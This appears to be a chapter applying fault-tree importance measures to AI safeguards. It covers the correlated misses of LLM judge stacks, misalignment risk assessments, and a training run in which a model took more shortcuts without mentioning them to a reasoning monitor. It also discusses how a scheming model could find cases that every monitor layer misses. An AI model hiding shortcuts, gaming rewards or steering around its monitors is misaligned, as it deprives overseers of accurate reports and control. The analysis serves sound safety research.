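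Jackson and colleagues add that most current models assume their parameters are independent, and that this assumption is rarely justified. The number of possible relationships grows quickly as parameters are added. The nine events in the code example form 36 pairs, and the tree treats the events in every pair as independent.

An earlier AI fault tree avoided the problem of numbers by having none. Barrett and Baum (2017), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, modelled a scenario in which an AI improves itself until it is far more intelligent than people and then causes a global catastrophe. Near the top of their tree are six conditions, all of which must hold:

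- such a takeoff is possible
- someone builds the initial AI
- containment fails
- human attempts to give the AI safe goals fail
- the AI does not make its own goals safe
- nothing deters it from acting unsafely

They added possible interventions to the tree, such as review boards for risky research and restrictions built into the AI, but considered the probabilities too uncertain to estimate without much more research.

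Some importance measures can be calculated from the tree's structure alone, but at this level they give all six conditions the same value. Each condition has an FV of 1, because making any one of them impossible would remove all the modelled risk. Each has a Birnbaum structural importance of 1/32, because a condition matters only when the other five all hold. RAW would distinguish the conditions, but it requires the missing probabilities.

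### Importance judgements in words

None of these works gives FV or RAW for the safeguards of a deployed AI system. The closest thing to an importance table is the misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026). It covers the risk that a model with access to an organization's systems would sabotage safety research, copy itself to outside computers or cause serious harm in some similar way. The blog post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains how Anthropic divides the main part of this risk into known misalignment, unknown misalignment that affects a model's behaviour generally, and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular situations. The risk from each is a product of three terms, much like a path in a fault tree.

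In its report, Anthropic rates most of the terms in words. Known misalignment certainly exists, but Anthropic describes the expected harm from it as low and says that catastrophic harm is likely to be mitigated. It considers severe general misalignment that nobody has noticed "very unlikely", but thinks it only "somewhat likely" that it could mitigate the harm. These ratings don't show which of the two contributes more to the total, so a developer would need at least rough numbers to multiply before deciding what to improve next.

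The post does identify its most important claim, which is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately get around the company's oversight. Several other claims rely on Anthropic not having seen certain kinds of misbehaviour, which is good evidence only if the models couldn't have hidden it. If the claim about covert capabilities were false, several of the low ratings would have to rise together. Identifying this claim is an informal version of RAW, because it involves considering how the whole assessment would change if one part failed.

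In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, made another informal importance judgement in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their fairly light review was based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. A year earlier, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) had also based its judgement of the risk partly on limited capabilities.

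In fault-tree terms, a catastrophe requires a misaligned model, safeguards that fail to stop it, and enough capability for the model to carry out the harm. Jurkovic and colleagues judged that limited capability was providing most of the protection. A plant owner who found that safety depended so heavily on one part would maintain it carefully, but an AI developer can't keep capability limited because its business is to make models more capable.

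The judgement may therefore not stay true for long. METR researchers track the length of the tasks that a model can complete half the time, where length is how long a skilled person would take. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found in November that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months on largely software tasks, or growing roughly tenfold a year. The same month, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low in that area too, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

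Longer tasks don't translate directly into a probability of catastrophe, but the code example shows how quickly a ranking could change. Suppose a more capable coordinator could defeat the redundancy one time in ten and evade monitoring one time in ten, instead of one in a hundred for each. Path 2 would become a hundred times as likely, and its share of the risk would rise from 8% to 90%, even if the coordinator were no more inclined to scheme. This would be hard to predict from the original RAW scores. Each of the two safeguards has a RAW of only 9.25, but if both were certain to fail, the risk would be 834 times its present level.

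## What happens when safeguards fail together

The code-deployment tree had three routes to harm. Many AI safeguards form a pure stack, a simpler structure in which a harmful action goes through only if every layer misses it. The fault tree is then a single AND gate, and its only minimal cut set contains every layer.

Two of the four measures can't rank the layers of a pure stack. Every layer has an FV of 1, like the six conditions in Barrett and Baum's tree, and an RRW with no upper limit. RAW still works. If a developer switches one layer off, the risk becomes the joint miss rate of the others, so

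RAW = P(all the others miss) / P(all miss) = 1 / P(this layer misses, given that all the others miss)

Birnbaum importance is the numerator of the first fraction, and it puts the layers in the same order as RAW.

If the layers are independent, a layer's miss rate on the cases that the others miss equals its ordinary miss rate. A filter that misses 10% of harmful actions then has a RAW of 10, and a developer can rank the layers by testing each one alone. Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show how much independence matters with an example of ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion times if their failures are independent, but 10% of the time if their failures are perfectly correlated. In the correlated case, each technique's RAW is 1, and nine of the ten could be removed without raising the risk.

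### Five layers tested on the same cases

Real safeguards fall somewhere in between. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured where, using 560 actions that an AI agent might propose and a safeguard should block, such as deleting data or exposing a password. One layer was a set of 174 rules that look for patterns in the text of the action. The other four were judges, general-purpose language models that read the action and return a verdict. The possible verdicts were allow, warn, block and escalate to a human. The figures below count escalation as a catch unless noted otherwise.

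The rules missed 75 of the 560 cases (13.4%), and a judge running on Anthropic's Claude Opus missed 59 (10.5%). If their misses were independent, about 8 cases would get past both, and 7 did. A second judge, running on the smaller Claude Haiku, also missed 59. If the two judges' misses were independent, about 6 cases would get past both, but 29 did.

From these counts, RAW for the Opus judge is 75/7, or about 10.7, when it is paired with the rules, because switching Opus off would let through 75 cases instead of 7. When it is paired with Haiku, RAW is 59/29, or about 2. If the safeguards failed independently, RAW would be 9.5 in both stacks. Both stacks use the same judge and the same cases, but Opus caught 68 of the 75 cases that the rules missed and only 30 of the 59 that Haiku missed. If the cases were a random sample, the 95% ranges for RAW would be roughly 5 to 26 with the rules and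 1.6 to 2.8 with Haiku. The ranges are wide because the counts are small, but they don't overlap.

The two judges fail together very often by nuclear standards. Of the 89 cases that at least one of them missed, a third were missed by both, whereas only 1.38% of failure events for the pair of emergency diesel generators involved both generators.

Yang converts the joint miss rate into the number of independent layers, each with the stack's average miss rate, that would perform equally well. The formula is ln(joint miss rate) / ln(geometric mean miss rate). It gives 1.32 for Opus and Haiku, so the second judge adds about a third of a layer. For Opus and the rules, it gives 2.06. Using a second judge from another company hardly helps, since pairing a DeepSeek model with each of the four original judges gave values between 1.31 and 1.43.

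It is unclear why the judges miss the same cases. Some cases may be hard for any language model, which would make even separately built judges fail together. Yang estimated that difficulty explains between 32% and 62% of the excess joint misses, depending on the measure of difficulty and whether escalation counts as a miss.

### An importance table for a real stack

Enough of the counts are available to calculate RAW for each layer in the full stack of five.

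| Layer | Misses alone | RAW if independent | RAW in the full stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 judge | 8 | 70 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku judge | 59 | 9.5 | 1 |
| Claude Opus judge | 59 | 9.5 | 1 |
| Rules | 75 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| Claude Sonnet judge | 95 | 5.9 | 1 |

The rules rank fourth of the five layers by their own miss rate but first by importance within the stack. Each of the three Claude judges has a RAW of 1, so dropping any one of them would let nothing extra through. Dropping all three wouldn't either, because the rules and the GPT-5.5 judge together miss two cases, the same number as all five layers.

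These values are fragile because they rest on only two joint misses, and they depend on what counts as a miss. The GPT-5.5 judge escalated 47 of the 560 cases to a human. If nobody is there to handle them, those cases become misses, and the judge's total rises from 8 to 55. The full stack still misses two, but RAW for the rules rises from 2.5 to 9.5. Each Claude judge still has a RAW of no more than 1.5, but dropping all three would now let through ten cases instead of two, a RAW of 5 for the group.

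Yang found five conclusions that reversed depending on whether escalation counted as a catch, and counting it as one always favoured the judge that escalated most. The right choice depends on the human reviewers, whom the study did not test. An analyst drawing a fault tree has to make this choice before calculating anything, because it determines what "the judge fails" means.

### An improvement that changed nothing

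In a pure stack of independent layers, FV is 1, so cutting one layer's miss rate by 20% should cut total risk by 20%. Yang's data can test this prediction. Yang added a pack of rules for cloud computing, which cut the rule layer's miss rate by 20%, from 13.9% to 11.1% with escalations counted as misses. Yang then combined the rules, with and without the pack, with each possible set of three judges. The pack caught no additional cases in any of these stacks. Nearly all of the rule layer's improvement was on the cloud cases, where all four judges already caught every case that the pack newly caught.

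This result comes from one pack and fewer than 20 newly caught cases, so it doesn't show that better rules are always redundant. But a team that tracked only the rule layer's score would have reported solid progress.

A layer that fails on different cases from the others can still have low importance if it misses too many. On 87 cases involving cloud services, software supply chains and similar areas that the standard rules don't target, the rules missed 46. Even a perfectly independent layer with that miss rate has a RAW of only about 1.9.

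There are other reasons to be cautious about the rules' good result. Yang's project had tuned the rules on some of the test cases. The data showed no detectable link between the rules' misses and the judges', but the uncertainty ranges were too wide to establish independence. On another team's set of risky code snippets, where every layer missed most cases, the rules and judges were only about midway between failing independently and failing together.

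It was also hard to be sure which model was judging. Yang requested Claude Opus 5, but an older version answered 50 of the 112 batches, and this was usually visible only in the log. The version can matter a great deal. Claude Sonnet 5 missed 95 cases, while Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 in a later run under slightly different conditions. The split between rules and judges remained despite these changes, but the individual miss rates shifted.

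### Seeing a failure and causing one

Finding a safeguard broken can raise the estimated risk more than switching it off does, as with the two pumps that shared a cause of failure.

*Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* (Gansch, Putze and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a self-driving car that has two sensors. The car misses an object if both sensors miss it. Small or partly hidden objects cause problems for one sensor, and distant objects and dense traffic cause problems for the other. The paper's fault tree treats these four conditions as independent, although dense traffic can also partly hide objects. The paper therefore also uses a causal Bayesian network, a diagram in which one condition can influence another. The numbers are invented but meant to be realistic.

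Hidden objects rank third of the four conditions by Birnbaum importance in the fault tree (0.000336) but first in the network (0.000439). Gansch and colleagues attribute the change to traffic as a shared cause. RRW for dense traffic and distant objects is unbounded in the fault tree, as it is for every layer of a pure stack, but only 3.59 and 2.31, respectively, in the network, where the sensors can also miss objects for other reasons.

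Hidden objects now rank first, but engineers shouldn't necessarily work on them first, because part of the score is due to traffic. Objects are more likely to be hidden on a busy road. When nothing hides the object, the risk is lower than average by a factor of 2.49. If engineers could stop objects from being hidden, the risk would fall by a factor of only 1.97, because the traffic would still be there. Gansch and colleagues recommend using the second kind of figure to choose safety measures.

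The same distinction applies to the two Claude judges. If a developer learns that Opus has missed a case, the chance that the case got past both judges rises from 5.2% to 49%, a factor of 9.5. Switching Opus off only doubles the risk. In a pure stack, the factor for an observed miss is always 1 divided by the layer's ordinary miss rate, however strongly the layers are linked. An analyst who calculated RAW from observed misses would therefore always get the answer for independent layers and overlook the links between them.

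### Choosing safeguards that fail differently

Dung and Mai apply similar reasoning to methods for making the model itself safe. They took seven techniques and seven conditions that might defeat them, and judged which conditions threaten which techniques. By their table, training a model on human ratings, the standard method, could fail under five conditions:

- AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly
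- models start pretending to be aligned early in training
- training on something narrow, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave broadly
- checking an answer is not much easier than producing it
- what a model learns in safety training carries over to new situations in dangerous ways

Training on an AI's ratings could also fail under any of the five conditions, as could weak-to-strong generalization, in which a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model. Both could also fail if AI systems collude. If a developer adds both methods to human ratings, any one of the five conditions could therefore still make all three fail.

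Other combinations do better, such as representation engineering with debate. Representation engineering, which changes the internal activity that corresponds to concepts such as honesty, is vulnerable only to early pretence and dangerous generalization. Debate, in which two AIs argue before a human judge, resists early pretence, so only dangerous generalization clearly threatens both techniques. Dung and Mai see a large opportunity in combining them if they turn out to be compatible.

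In their table, no single condition clearly defeats both representation engineering and Scientist AI, a proposed system that explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals. In fault-tree terms, every minimal cut set for this pair contains at least two conditions. For example, both would fail if models pretend to be aligned and developers also refuse to use Scientist AI, whose main weakness is that it would probably perform worse than ordinary models. It is also unclear whether Scientist AI can be combined with today's training methods at all.

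Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often prefer a technique that fails differently from the others, even if it fails more often. The RAW formula and Yang's counts both support this. In Yang's counts, the rules miss more cases than Haiku does but work much better in combination with Opus. The table is weaker evidence than those counts. Its entries are the judgements of two researchers, who call them highly exploratory. It also doesn't include the likelihood of each condition, which matters because five shared conditions that almost never occur would be less important than one that probably will.

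### Safeguards that weaken each other

An extra layer can also do harm. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts (ways of scoring well without doing the task properly) was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the run, the model's use of shortcut-related terms fell by 61%, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

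This was a small run, not part of any production model. In a comparable run where the penalty was calculated without the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start, which suggests the penalty was responsible.

Suppose a monitor reads the reasoning and catches every shortcut the model mentions. The penalty would have raised the monitor's miss rate from 11.2% to 36.4%. Leaving aside the 26% rise, which may have had other causes, the penalty's RAW is 11.2/36.4, or about 0.3, so switching off the penalty would have cut undetected shortcuts by more than two thirds.

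A fault tree built from failures with AND and OR gates can't produce a RAW below 1, because it describes a coherent system, in which the failure of a part never makes things better. An analyst who put the penalty and the monitor under an AND gate would credit the penalty with reducing risk. Andrews and Beeson (2003), in *Birnbaum's Measure of Component Importance for Noncoherent Systems*, warn that the standard measures are generally misleading for noncoherent systems.

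Their remedy is to split Birnbaum importance into the probability that the system is working but would fail if the part failed, and the probability that it is working but would fail if the part were repaired. The ordinary formula, R(1) − R(0), subtracts one from the other, so a safeguard that prevents as much harm as it causes would score zero and look irrelevant, even though it matters a great deal and needs redesigning. The penalty on shortcuts may be such a safeguard. Google responded by continuing to discourage shortcuts without penalizing what a model writes in its reasoning.

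### When someone wants them to fail

None of these measurements involved anyone trying to get past the whole stack. An intelligent adversary, whether a person or a scheming model, can look for cases that every layer misses, as a saboteur at a power plant could, and make otherwise independent failures coincide. Yang warns developers not to treat the near-independence of rules and judges as protection against such an attack.

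RAW loses its usual meaning when someone can choose which cases to try. Two of Yang's 560 cases got past all five layers. Someone who could reliably find such cases would succeed every time, with or without any particular layer, so every layer's RAW would be 1. A layer helps by making such cases harder to find. Someone drawing from the 560 at random would need about 280 tries on average against all five layers, and 112 if the rules layer were removed. Someone who learned from each refusal would need fewer, but how many fewer can't be calculated from miss rates.

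Testing each layer separately against an adversary doesn't solve this. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) explains that the full stack can perform better or worse than those tests suggest, because the layers run in sequence and one can change what the next one receives.

Gutfraind and Bier (2025), in *From nuclear safety to LLM security*, consider PRA impractical for systems built on language models, especially against adversaries who adapt. They recommend engineering methods that don't need probabilities, such as using several different kinds of filter, designing systems to stop safely when something looks wrong, and making defences unpredictable. But they expect probabilistic methods to become more useful as data accumulate.

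The objection is strongest for future systems that could plan around their safeguards. With current systems, much of the danger comes from mistakes, such as an agent deleting the wrong files, and nobody is steering those mistakes towards gaps in the safeguards. The measurements are also relevant to attacks. An adversary can always do at least as well as chance, so two judges that often miss the same accidental failures will do no better against a deliberate attack. However, a low joint miss rate on accidental failures doesn't guarantee a low rate under attack.
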